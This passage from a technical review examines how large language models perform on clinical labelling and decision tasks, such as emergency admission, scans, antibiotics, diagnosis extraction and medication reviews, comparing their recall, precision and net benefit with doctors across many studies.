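At a threshold of 5%, the resident does worse than a policy of admitting everyone, because the resident misses 87 admissions and misses count so heavily at that threshold. Over-predicting admissions, as the model does, would be right for a department that worried that much about missing them. With prompt C, the model does better than the resident up to a threshold of about 19%.

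GPT-4-turbo looks closer to the resident on scans, but it does less well when judged by net benefit. The hospital scanned 63% of patients, so scanning everyone is hard to beat at low thresholds. With prompt A, the model is the best of the three policies only at thresholds between about 27% and 31%. Scanning everyone is better below that range, and following the resident is better above it. With each of the other prompts, the model found fewer of the scanned patients than the resident and raised more false alarms, so it is worse than the resident at every threshold. The question is also crude, because a single threshold for "a scan" can't be right for both a chest X-ray and an abdominal CT, which differ greatly in cost and radiation.

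For antibiotics, by contrast, GPT-4-turbo did better than the resident. It identified ten more of the treated patients and raised 25 fewer false alarms, so its net benefit is higher at any threshold. Its recall was 62% and its specificity was 86%. GPT-3.5-turbo flagged 804 of the 1,000 patients based on the same notes.

Williams and colleagues summarise these results by accuracy, the share of all answers that match the reference. Averaged over the three questions, GPT-4-turbo was 8 percentage points less accurate than the resident, and GPT-3.5-turbo was 24 points less accurate. This average hides the reversal on antibiotics, where GPT-4-turbo scored between 82% and 83%, depending on the prompt, and the resident scored 78%. Accuracy is also a poor guide to the antibiotic result, because never prescribing antibiotics would have been correct for 82.8% of these patients. The true and false positives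 are better evidence that GPT-4-turbo did well on this question.

### What the stricter prompts removed

A prompt can tell a model to recommend something only "if absolutely required". Whether this helps with over-prediction depends on how many of the flags it removes were correct. On the 1,000 realistic visits, switching from prompt A to prompt C changed GPT-4-turbo's totals as follows:

| Question | Correct flags lost | False flags removed | Share of lost flags that were correct |
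|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 5 | 151 | 3% |
| Scan | 81 | 76 | 52% |
| Antibiotics | 24 | 39 | 38% |

For admission, the stricter prompt removed very few correct flags relative to false ones, and it raises net benefit at any threshold above about 3%. For scans, it removed slightly more correct flags than false ones, so only a department with a threshold above 52% would gain. For antibiotics, the break-even threshold is 38%. The same prompt therefore partly corrected over-prediction on admission but did harm on scans, where over-prediction was a much smaller problem.

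Most of the improvement on admission came from the sentence added in prompt B, which removed 121 false flags and lost four correct ones. Letting the model explain its answer removed another 30 false flags, but including "Let's think step by step" then added 43. Even with prompt C, the model recommended admission for 65% of the patients. Changing the prompt had less effect on GPT-3.5-turbo, which still flagged 707 of the 1,000 patients under its strictest prompt for antibiotics.

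Williams and colleagues tried only these variations and gave the models no worked examples. They say it is unclear how much prompt wording alone could improve the results.

### The resident's moving operating point

A resident with two years of postgraduate training also labelled 200 visits from each balanced sample. A different mix of patients should not by itself change recall or specificity. GPT-4-turbo's recall and specificity hardly changed between the balanced and the realistic samples, but the doctor's changed more.

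| Question | Prevalence, realistic sample | Doctor, balanced sample | Doctor, realistic sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 24% | 73 / 74 | 63 / 90 |
| Scan | 63% | 76 / 79 | 84 / 70 |
| Antibiotics | 17% | 64 / 78 | 56 / 83 |

The last two columns again give recall and then specificity. The doctor became stricter where the action was rarer than in the balanced sample, and more lenient for scans, which were more common. Some of this may be chance, since 200 visits is a small sample, but the shift was in the expected direction for all three questions. This is probably because a person reading many notes knows or notices roughly how many patients are admitted to hospital, and adjusts. The model read each note in a separate request, so it couldn't learn the rate from the other notes.

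On the balanced sample of 200 visits, the doctor gave 26 false alarms among the 100 patients whom the hospital had sent home. At the real prevalence, the rate was about 10 in 100. When an action is rare, a balanced test can therefore make doctors look more prone to false alarms than they are at work, which matters when comparing them with models.

### Newer models asked about admission

Later tests of the admission question have had mixed results. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models the triage details of 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki. For each patient, the models received a short English text with age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs, much less than a doctor's full note. In response to a single prompt, they had to give an urgency score, a clinic and a 1 or 0 for admission.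 The reference was the physicians' decision.

Qwen 3, from Alibaba, predicted admission too often, with recall of about 79% and specificity of about 57%. DeepSeek v3.1 tended to do the same. Claude Sonnet 4, from Anthropic, was nearly balanced, with recall of about 75% and specificity of about 76%. GPT-5 Instant, the quick-answer version of OpenAI's GPT-5, identified fewer than 25% of the admitted patients and had a specificity of about 85%. It is unclear whether GPT-5 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering, favours one type of error, because Nedos and colleagues describe its errors in one place as dangerously skewed towards missed admissions and in another as among the most balanced.

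The imbalance between Qwen's false admissions and its missed ones implies that the doctors admitted a little under 30% of the patients. On that estimate, Qwen's precision was about 42% and Claude Sonnet 4's about 55%. GPT-5 Instant tended not to recommend admission, but its precision would still have been below 40%. Its agreement with the doctors was close to chance.

The same models also rated urgency on a five-level scale. All seven, including GPT-5 Instant, overstated it on average compared with the physicians. A single reply from GPT-5 Instant could therefore err towards both "urgent" and "send home". Finding out which way a model errs requires testing it on the exact question it will answer.

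GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, also tended to answer no. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* (2026) reports tests on the emergency records of 97 patients who had moved from an ordinary ward to intensive care, and whose diagnosis might have been missed in the emergency department. GPT-5 mini had a recall of 5.6% and a specificity of 97.5%, which corresponds to finding one of the 18 true cases and raising two false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4 found ten of the 18 but raised 28 false alarms.

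### More information, more admissions

In *Evaluating GPT-4o for emergency disposition of complex respiratory cases with pulmonology consultation* (Yıldırım, Aykut and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, over-predicted more when it had more data. The study covered 221 patients at a hospital in Türkiye who had lung problems serious enough for a chest CT and a specialist's opinion. The specialists admitted 78% of them. GPT-4o had to choose between discharge, an ordinary ward and intensive care. The researchers gave it each case three times, with more data each time, always as structured values or a report summary and not as a doctor's note.

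| Information given | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, oxygen and blood gases | 76.9% | 56.2% | 86.4% |
| The same plus laboratory results | 86.1% | 37.5% | 83.2% |
| The same plus chest CT findings | 91.9% | 20.8% | 80.7% |

Admitting everyone would have given a precision of 78%.

With the full data, the model recommended admission for 43 more patients than it had with the least data, and 26 of those extra recommendations (60%) were correct. Specialists had also admitted 60% (40 of 67) of the patients the model recommended discharging when it had the least data. On balance, the laboratory and CT results led the model to recommend admission more often without helping it choose which patients to admit. A plausible reason is that test results in ill patients nearly always contain something abnormal, and each abnormality is a reason to admit. But the differences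 in overall accuracy between the three versions were not statistically significant, and results from a small group of very ill patients are a poor guide to an ordinary emergency department.

More information can also reduce false positives. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 31 studies, describes a test by Rodriguez-Nava and colleagues in which a model looked for bloodstream infections caused by central lines (tubes into large veins). Specificity was 35% when the model was given only parts of the chart and 75% when it was also given the missing parts. The added parts could contain another explanation for the infection, which would rule the case out.

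### Antibiotics: whether to treat and what to give

Most research on antibiotics since Williams and colleagues has concerned which drug to give, rather than whether to give one. The evidence is thin, as only ten of the 31 studies that Gorenshtein and colleagues reviewed used real clinical data, while the rest used invented or curated cases. Twelve of the studies covered antibiotic stewardship (using antibiotics only where needed and choosing the narrowest drug that will work). In these, models agreed with infectious-disease specialists about half the time.

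*Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 with doctors on the same 493 admissions to a Bucharest hospital. Empiric antibiotics are those that doctors start before they know which organism is causing the infection. The model received structured data from the first 24 hours of each admission and a summary of local resistance patterns. It recommended regimens long after the patients had left the hospital.

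The researchers looked at three groups of broad-spectrum antibiotics, which kill many kinds of bacteria. Hospitals try to limit their use to keep resistance from spreading. The researchers wrote rules for when each group was justified, such as for septic shock or a previous resistant infection. Doctors gave at least one of these drugs in 58.6% of admissions, and GPT-5.2 recommended one in 39.6%. The doctors' choices broke the rules in 17.0% of admissions, and the model's did in 4.9%.

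If choosing a broad-spectrum drug counts as a positive prediction and the rules are the reference standard, the doctors' precision was about 71% and the model's about 88%. So the doctors over-predicted the need for broad-spectrum drugs, while the model erred towards narrower treatment.

Narrow treatment is dangerous if it misses the organism. In 158 admissions, a laboratory had grown the organism and tested it against antibiotics. The doctors' regimen was active against it in 61% of these admissions, and the model's in 70%. This is somewhat reassuring, but patients with a usable culture are not typical. The summary of local resistance also covered whole calendar years, so for some patients it included bacteria that the laboratory identified only after the patient was admitted.

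The comparison also favours the model because the rules depend on facts in the record, which was all the model had to work from. A doctor who chose a stronger drug after seeing a patient deteriorate broke the rules unless someone had recorded the reason. Antonie and colleagues wrote the rules themselves and present the result as agreement with those rules, not as proof of better care.

The study also can't show whether GPT-5.2 recommends antibiotics for people who don't need them. The researchers excluded 262 admissions because the patients had not received antibiotics within 24 hours, which removed the people on whom a false positive could occur. The model advised against antibiotics in only five of the remaining 493 admissions, and nobody knows whether those five patients could safely have gone without them. The San Francisco counts are still more informative about the decision whether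 to treat at all, even though the models tested there are old.

### Medication reviews in the NHS

A medication review asks whether any of a patient's medicines needs changing. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b on this task with records from National Health Service (NHS) general practices in north-west England. OpenAI released the model in August 2025 for anyone to run on their own computers. The model worked from coded entries for diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, because the data contained no free text.

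The researchers chose 300 patients from a pool of 200,000. A hundred had triggered at least one of ten automatic prescribing-safety rules, such as one that detects a beta-blocker prescribed to someone with asthma. Another hundred had triggered none but resembled the first group in age, sex and number of medicines. The last hundred had also triggered none, and the model had flagged half of them. After the researchers removed records with poor data, 277 patients remained.

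An experienced clinician judged that 206 of the 277 patients (74%) had an issue that needed action. The model flagged all 206, and it also flagged 12 of the 71 patients without one. Recall was 100%, specificity 83.1% and precision 94.5%. The model flagged 218 patients in total, so it over-predicted very little.

Those figures only cover whether the model correctly judged that a patient had a problem. The model also had to name the issues and propose what to do. It got everything right for 130 patients (46.9%), including the 59 it correctly left alone. Of the 218 patients it flagged, 71 (33%) had a fully correct list of issues and a correct proposal. In 57 patients with a real problem, the model mixed correct issues with false ones, and in half of those patients 60% or fewer of the listed issues were correct. A patient-level score counts each of these patients as a true positive, so it leaves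 out many of the false alarms.

The 94.5% is the relevant figure when a pharmacist uses the flag as a reason to open the record. If a practice carried out the proposals without checking them, the relevant figure would be much closer to 33%, though another 46 proposals were partly right.

The sample deliberately included many difficult patients, so Normand and colleagues also estimated how the model would perform in the general population. They weighted the 95 usable patients from the last group by how often the model flags such people, and estimated a prevalence of 41.5%, a specificity of 92.3% and a precision of 90.2%. The precision is based on 51 flags, of which five were wrong, so it could plausibly be between about 79% and 96%. The prevalence implies that two in five adults need a change to their medicines or are missing a test. That is a high figure, and it depends on one reviewer's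 agreement with the model.

#### How the reviewer's judgement depended on the model

The reviewer saw the model's output while judging each patient. People tend to drift towards an answer they have been shown, which is called anchoring. Normand and colleagues estimated this effect by running the model ten times on each patient and comparing the new answers with the original ones. The model repeated its original answer 96.4% of the time for patients it had flagged, but only 62.9% of the time for patients it had not.

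If the reviewer had judged independently, a fresh run should have agreed with the reviewer about as often as the original run did. Normand and colleagues calculated that a fresh run would agree for at most 87.8% of patients, while the original run agreed for 95.7%. They interpret the difference of 7.9 percentage points as the minimum effect of anchoring.

The effect is mostly on false positives. By the same calculation, about 45 of the 71 patients who had no issue would go unflagged in a fresh run, a specificity of 63% instead of 83%. The perfect recall is open to doubt for the same reason, since a reviewer who sees "no issue" may not look hard for one.

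#### Five kinds of failure

Normand and colleagues sorted 178 failures in 148 patients into five patterns.

| Pattern | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when the facts were uncertain | 51 | Advised withholding methotrexate without asking the specialist responsible for it |
| Applying a guideline without regard to the patient | 49 | Wanted to restart four heart medicines in a frail woman of 80 |
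| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Took two strengths of ramipril for a duplicate, when together they made up the dose |
| Factual errors | 25 | Believed that a brand of heart drug contained clopidogrel |
| Ignoring the steps needed to make a change safely | 23 | Advised stopping amitriptyline at once instead of tapering it |

Only 14% of the failures were factual errors. In most of the others, the model had the relevant rule right but applied it to a patient it didn't suit. The ramipril error happened even though the prompt included a warning that doctors often combine two prescriptions to reach a dose, and an instruction not to be "overly cautious" about acceptable patterns. The researchers suspect that another instruction in the prompt, which called for specific and decisive action, contributed to the overconfidence.

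Normand and colleagues ran the model at three levels of reasoning effort and had another model score its lists of issues against the clinician's comments. Going from medium to high effort raised recall from 57% to 62% but lowered precision from 69% to 62%, so a larger share of the listed issues were false alarms.

### When the reference is what the doctor did

In the emergency studies, a false positive is a "yes" from the model for something the hospital did not do. Some of those patients may have needed it. Conversely, if a doctor gave antibiotics for a viral infection and the model's answer was also "yes", that counts as a true positive. A model that matched every decision the hospital made would have a precision of 100%, even though it would reproduce all the unnecessary prescriptions. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may not reflect best practice or the standard elsewhere.

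The recorded decision may also depend on information the model never saw, such as an unexpected finding on a scan ordered after the examination, or the patient having nobody at home. On antibiotics, the resident read the same extracts and had a precision of only 40%, with 142 false positives, so a bias towards yes can't explain all of the model's false positives. On admission, however, the resident's precision was more than twice GPT-4-turbo's, and missing information can't explain that difference.

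Following patients after the decision gives limited evidence of whether a false positive was an error. In the Turkish study, the specialists discharged 38 patients whom GPT-4o, given the full data, would have admitted. All 38 count as false positives, but 11 returned to the emergency department within 14 days, and the model may have been right about some of them. A return visit doesn't prove that the first discharge was a mistake, and the other 27 patients did not return in that time.

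Normand and colleagues considered using the record as their reference, but it didn't work. They compared past medication reviews coded as finding a problem with those coded as finding none. Medicines changed within three months in 30.8% of the first group and 30.2% of the second, so a change of prescription gave almost no indication of whether there had been a problem. The safety rules were not reliable enough either. Of 73 patients who had triggered a valid rule, the clinician thought 22 needed no action on it, though 20 of those had some other issue. Using a reviewer avoided the need to rely on the record or the rules, but it introduced the anchoring.

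A panel of doctors who don't see the model's answer avoids both difficulties. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians read each case separately and took the majority view as correct. The questions were whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. Most of the five models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. Using hospital decisions as the reference therefore doesn't fully explain the over-prediction. Under some conditions, however, DeepSeek-R1-32B recommended too much care for some patients and too little for others.

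The size of the gap is harder to trust. The researchers scored the physicians against the majority of the physicians' own readings, which inflates their scores. The cases were also short texts, such as exam questions and posts from an online medical forum. A forum post may leave out the examination findings and test results that would let a doctor say no with confidence, so a model could behave differently with a full chart.

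## Tests on past records: labelling notes for diagnoses

A diagnosis should be easier to label than a decision to admit a patient, which depends partly on things that no note records. A doctor has usually either written the diagnosis down or left evidence of it, such as a prescription for insulin. Even so, given the same notes and the same question, some models flag nearly every patient and others miss most of the true cases.

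### Forty-six models on the same notes

Mukherjee and colleagues made the widest comparison, testing 46 models on 180 admission notes from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center in Bethesda and 200 discharge notes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The task was to label the notes for 29 conditions from a standard list of illnesses that patients often have alongside the one that brought them to hospital. Four of the models were commercial products from OpenAI and Anthropic. The other 42 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families.

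The table shows nine of the models. Size is the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The last column is recall divided by precision.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Recall | Precision | Flags per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 0.5 | 100% | 15% | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 84% | 35% | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 76% | 54% | 1.4 |
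| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | 76% | 70% | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 72 | 69% | 77% | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | unpublished | 67% | 79% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 | unpublished | 61% | 83% | 0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 | 58% | 81% | 0.7 |

Only small models over-predicted heavily here. Nine of the 46 models raised more than two flags per true case, and all nine have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Half of the models raised fewer flags than there were true cases, including all four commercial ones, which missed between 33% and 39% of true cases. Some small models also under-predicted. Qwen 2 VL 2B, which can read images as well as text, found only 7.5% of true cases, with a precision of 91%.

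The best of these models depends on what happens after a flag. With 1,666 true labels in the data, the percentages mean that Llama 3 8B made about 1,400 correct and 2,640 false flags, Llama 3.3 70B about 1,260 and 550, and GPT-4 about 1,010 and 210. Switching from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.3 70B removes about 15 false flags for every correct one lost, while switching from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-4 removes only 1.4. By net benefit, Llama 3.3 70B is the best of the three for any action with a threshold between about 6% and 42%. GPT-4 has the highest precision but is the best choice only for actions with a higher threshold.

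Results also varied by condition, partly because some conditions were much rarer than others. All four model families did best on hypertension, where the average F1 was 77% for the Llama models and 93% for the Claude models. But half of the notes were positive for hypertension, so flagging every note would have scored 67%. For drug abuse, with nine positive notes out of 380, the Llama models averaged 12% and the Claude models 77%. HIV infection was also rare, but the Claude and GPT models agreed with the human labels on all 12 cases, probably because the diagnosis tends to appear by name in the notes.

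### What size and release date changed

To separate the effects of model size and release date, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted two regressions to the open-weight models' answers. The recall regression used only the note-condition pairs that the human readers had labelled yes, and estimated the chance that a model also answered yes. The precision regression used only the pairs for which a model had answered yes, and estimated the chance that the human label was also yes. Both adjusted for model family, release date and note length.

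A tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the odds that a model flags a true case by 1.06, and the odds that a flag is correct by 3.6 (log-odds coefficients of 0.055 for recall and 1.275 for precision). A model with 75% recall and 35% precision would move to about 76% and 66%.

Small and large models can differ in which cases they find, even though the coefficient for recall is small. Some of the smallest models flagged nearly everything and others almost nothing, and these extremes partly cancel out in the average. Within a single generation, recall could fall steeply as size increased. Llama 3 70B had a recall of 67%, compared with 84% for Llama 3 8B, but its precision was more than twice as high.

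Newer open-weight models had higher precision and lower recall than older ones, but the trade-off was not always worthwhile. Llama 3.1 8B produced about 1,580 fewer false flags than Llama 3 8B and about 130 fewer correct ones. Qwen 2.5 72B produced about 120 fewer false flags than Qwen 2 72B but about 170 fewer correct ones, so a hospital switching to the newer model would benefit only if its threshold were above 59%.

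A second study, *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026), supports the link between size and precision. It compared open-weight models with a chart review of 10,659 adults admitted to hospital in Calgary. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 97% recall and 40% precision, while Llama 3 70B averaged 96% and 70%. Phi 4, which is between them in size, had the highest precision of the three (77%) but only 81% recall, so size is not the only influence.

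Both studies tested Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 70B. Precision differed by no more than five percentage points between the studies, but recall was 26 to 29 points higher in Calgary. The studies used different notes and conditions, and any of these differences could have changed the operating point. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model's recall on the hospital's own notes will be as high as in a published test.

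#### How far to trust the labels

The reference standard in the 46-model study has clear weaknesses. A medical student labelled the Bethesda notes and a first-year radiology resident labelled the Boston ones. A senior radiologist supervised them and spot-checked their work, but nobody labelled any note twice, so the rate of human error is unknown. The prompt also didn't explain whether to count past illnesses. If a note mentions an old episode of depression, a model's "yes" could count as correct or as a false positive, depending on how the labeller understood the task.

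Mukherjee and colleagues used one fixed prompt and dropped the 4% of answers that were missing or unusable. Most of the dropped answers came from four older models. One of these, Qwen 1 14B, gave no usable answer 65% of the time, so its reported scores mean little. These problems are too small to explain the difference between 15% and 83% precision, but they could easily explain a difference of a few points between models with similar scores.

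Nearly all of the 46 models date from 2024 or earlier, so their average performance is weak evidence of how well current models perform. Hospitals may still use some of the small models tested, which are cheap and can run on a local computer without sending patient data elsewhere.

### Newer models on real notes

Newer open-weight models can be precise. *Identifying interstitial lung disease with large language models on clinical notes* (Larghero, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2026) covers 309 cancer patients whose billing records contained a code for interstitial lung disease, an inflammation or scarring of the lungs that some cancer drugs cause. Two lung specialists decided which patients had the disease. Working from the notes alone, Qwen3-32B flagged 49% of the patients, with a precision of 79%. An existing rule applied to billing codes flagged 51%, with a precision of 65%.

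When Qwen3-14B had both notes and billing records, it flagged 75 patients (24%), and every flag was correct. But the flags from Qwen3-32B included about 120 true cases, so the Qwen3-14B setup missed at least 45 patients, and its recall was at most 63%. A doctor looking for a potentially fatal side effect might not accept that many missed cases.

A drug-safety researcher might value precision because false positives hide a drug's effect by mixing unaffected patients into the group counted as ill. Larghero and colleagues simulated a drug that triples the odds of the disease. A study would observe an odds ratio of 2.67 using the labels the model produced from notes and billing records, but only 1.07 using the billing rule. A reliable study would need 591 patients with the model's labels and 27,200 with the billing rule. However, every patient in the test already had a code for the disease, so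 cases were common, and precision would be lower among patients in general.

Evidence on current commercial models is more scattered. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026) used GPT-5.2 to label 100 neurology notes for 17 kinds of neurological finding and reported near human-level agreement. However, agreement alone doesn't show whether a model's errors are mostly false positives or false negatives.

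*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent systems on 508 questions about 68 Stanford patients, who had a median of 400 notes each. The models answered in free text, so the researchers scored facts instead of labels. Given the most recent notes, Claude Opus 4.7 included 78% of the facts in the reference answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro 73% and GPT-5.4 72%. Only 43% of the facts in Claude Opus 4.7's answers appeared in the reference, but the extra facts were nearly all true, just not needed for the answer. When the researchers checked a random sample of 50 queries across different models, 99.2% of the stated facts were faithful to the patient's record. The 43% precision therefore can't be compared with the precision of a yes-or-no label.

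### When the record does not settle the question

A yes-or-no prompt forces an answer even when the notes don't contain one. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave the models two further options: "Indeterminate: Lack of Data" when necessary evidence is missing or unreliable, and "Indeterminate: Medically Ambiguous" when the evidence is present but doesn't support a single defensible reading.

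One of their 25 questions is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The answer depends on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. One reading far enough above the patient's usual level is sufficient for a yes. A no requires at least two readings in the 48 hours, none of them high, because a single normal reading could miss the peak. A patient whose only reading is normal belongs under lack of data. A patient on long-term dialysis counts as medically ambiguous, since the usual thresholds don't apply.

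The researchers tested 16 systems on 750 cases from the Boston hospital's records. Each system combined a language model with software tools for searching the record, and had to decide for itself what to look up. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 76.1%, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 75.6%. All 16 systems did better on definite answers than on indeterminate ones:

| Correct answer | Lowest F1 among the systems | Highest F1 |
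|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| No | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Lack of data | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Medically ambiguous | 0.34 | 0.60 |

The systems gave a definite answer in 21% to 55% of cases where the correct answer was "indeterminate", but wrongly answered "indeterminate" in only 7% to 17% of cases where the record supported a definite answer. Chatrath and colleagues conclude that every system gives definite answers too readily.

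That conclusion is too strong for some of the systems, because the two rates have very different denominators. The published percentages imply that only 150 of the 750 cases were indeterminate. Claude Opus 5 gave a definite answer to 48 of those, but answered indeterminate in 63 of the 600 settled cases. In total it answered indeterminate 165 times, more than the 150 in the reference labels. Six other systems also exceeded 150. The main fault of these seven was poor discrimination, because they answered indeterminate in the wrong cases. The remaining nine, including MiniMax M3 with the 55% rate, answered indeterminate too rarely overall.

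These figures also don't establish a lean towards yes, because Chatrath and colleagues don't divide the unwarranted definite answers into yes and no. They describe one case in detail, and there the lean was strong. The question concerned the possible triggers of a patient's hepatic encephalopathy, which is confusion caused by liver failure. One possible trigger is infection of the fluid that collects in the abdomen, and nobody had sampled this patient's fluid. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer, and 12 of those answered yes, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. Seven of the 13 said there was no infection, although no test had ruled it out. Here an unjustified yes rested on an unjustified claim that a disease was absent, so a yes in this kind of audit isn't the same as a positive diagnosis.

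Rerunning a system would not expose most of these errors. The researchers ran five systems three times each on a subset of 148 cases. Depending on the system, 13.5% to 20.9% of the cases received the same wrong answer all three times.

The reference answers came mostly from models too. Three systems applied the detailed criteria to each case and the majority answer became the reference, with clinicians deciding the 11 cases on which all three differed. Clinicians also checked a sample of 70 cases and agreed with the reference on 64. They agreed on all 46 cases where the three systems had been unanimous, but on only 18 of the 24 where the systems had split. The clinicians worked from the systems' reports and did not search the records themselves, so they could have missed evidence that all three systems had overlooked. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested against a reference they had helped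 to set, which may have favoured them.

### Rating how severe a symptom is

Some labels depend on severity. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, used transcripts of psychiatric interviews with 101 cancer patients. During the interviews, psychiatrists rated up to 39 symptoms and related problems per patient from 0 to 3, and a rating of 2 or more counted as clinically significant. Of the psychiatrists' 3,931 ratings, 743 (19%) were clinically significant. Three models then rated the same items from the Korean transcripts.

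| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 86% | 88% | 83% |
| Precision | 82% | 76% | 73% |
| False positives | 142 | 211 | 225 |
| Missed cases | 106 | 90 | 130 |
| Overestimates as share of errors | 57% | 70% | 63% |
| Flags per true case | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.13 |

The share of errors that were overestimates exaggerates the models' tendency to over-predict. There were more than four times as many non-cases as cases, so the models had far more opportunities to raise a false alarm than to miss a case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 16% more cases than there were, Gemini 2.5 Flash 13% more and GPT-4o 5% more. The excess was statistically significant for Claude and Gemini but not for GPT-4o. It occurred even though the prompt told the models to choose the lower rating when the evidence was unclear.

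A psychiatrist reviewed every disagreement without knowing which model had produced it, and judged that 29% to 39% of them came from ambiguity in what the patient had said. With those excluded, GPT-4o's errors were almost evenly divided, with 73 overestimates and 78 underestimates. Claude still had more overestimates than underestimates (145 to 68), as did Gemini (141 to 96).

The most common clear error was misapplying the severity scale, for instance by misjudging how often a symptom occurred or how much it interfered with daily life. This usually raised Claude's and Gemini's ratings. Both models also often missed distress that patients expressed only indirectly, which lowered the ratings. Some less common errors always raised the rating, such as treating the physical effects of cancer as psychological distress, or counting a symptom from outside the one-to-two-week period in question.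 Irrelevant material usually raises a rating, which may partly explain why models overestimate.

These results come from one language and a narrow group of patients, 88 of whom were women and 70 of whom had breast cancer. The psychiatrists could also see and hear the patients, whereas the models had only text.

### The same model with a different label

Larger models were generally more precise in these studies, and newer ones often were, but the type of label can matter as much as the model. In *Development of a benchmarking dataset for symptom detection using large language models*, Davis, Durieux and colleagues (2026) cut 264 simulated consultations into 3,085 short excerpts, 68% of which mentioned a symptom. When the task was to detect whether an excerpt mentioned any symptom, Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 100% and a precision of 69%, so it flagged nearly every excerpt. When the task was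 to identify specific symptoms, its recall for pain was 61% and its precision 92%. The model therefore over-predicted the broad label but under-predicted pain. The two tasks had separate prompts, so the wording may explain some of the change.

The difference persisted in a larger model. Llama 3.3 70B had 99% recall and 78% precision for any symptom, but 64% recall and 91% precision for pain. A broad label is probably easier to over-apply because almost any stretch of a medical conversation contains something that could count.

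Specific diagnoses also differ from one another. *irAE-GPT* reports tests of three OpenAI models that searched notes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center for harms caused by cancer immunotherapy.

| Condition | GPT-3.5 recall / precision | GPT-4 recall / precision | GPT-4o recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underactive thyroid | 94% / 43% | 94% / 42% | 94% / 69% |
| Rash | 68% / 54% | 79% / 35% | 79% / 39% |
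| Nerve damage | 10% / 22% | 41% / 55% | 29% / 60% |

GPT-4o removed many false alarms for thyroid disease without missing more cases. For rash, both newer models found more cases than GPT-3.5 but were less precise. All three models missed most cases of nerve damage. An average over these conditions would hide that GPT-4o raised about two flags for every true case of rash but only one for every two true cases of nerve damage.

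Combining labels from several notes into one label per patient can also lower precision. In *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing*, GPT-4 extracted patients' age at diagnosis. Its recall was perfect for both notes and patients, but its precision fell from 87% per note to 59% per patient.

With yes-or-no labels, specificity can fall when the labels for separate notes are combined into one label per patient. Suppose that a hospital counts a patient as positive if the model flags any of the patient's notes, and that the model has a specificity of 95% on each note. If the errors are independent, a patient with ten notes who doesn't have the condition has a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of being correctly labelled negative. To reach a specificity of 95% per patient, the model would need about 99.5% per note. Real errors are not independent, because doctors copy text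 from one note to the next, so the loss would usually be smaller. But it grows with the length of the record, so the patients with the most notes are the most likely to receive a false label.

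## Reviews of individual false positives and the corrections tried

Precision reflects the number of false positives but not their causes. To find the causes, someone has to compare each note with the model's answer, and researchers who have done this keep finding the same ones. Sometimes the note lacks the fact that would have ruled the condition out. In other cases the model accepts a related but different concept, mistakes symptoms for a diagnosis, treats a past illness as current, overlooks a "no", or infers a disease from a drug. Many apparent false positives also turn out to be correct because the human label was wrong.

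These reviews rarely found invented facts. Goodman and colleagues checked 117 of GPT-4 Turbo's explanations, including those for all the disputed notes, and found no factual errors or misquotations. When the model was wrong, it had usually quoted real text but inferred more from it than it supported.

### Missing context

US hospitals count bloodstream infections that come from central lines, but not those that the patient already had on admission or that spread from elsewhere in the body. Rodriguez-Nava, Egoryan and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a large language model for identifying central line-associated bloodstream infections*, gave GPT-4 Turbo the records of 40 Stanford patients, half of whom had a central line infection. The model could accept only limited text, so they pasted in the blood culture results and the last two progress notes from the days around the infection. The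 model flagged 16 of the 20 infections and wrongly flagged 13 of the other 20 patients, a recall of 80% and a specificity of 35%.

The researchers traced 11 of the 17 errors to facts missing from that text. Four of the false positives were patients who already had the infection when they arrived. In four others, a culture from elsewhere in the body pointed to a different source. When the researchers supplied the missing facts, the model corrected 10 of the 11 answers, which raised recall to 90% and specificity to 75%.

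The improved figures are probably close to a best case, because the researchers added facts only where the model had been wrong and already knew which facts mattered. Longer records might also have turned some correct answers into errors, which this design could not detect.

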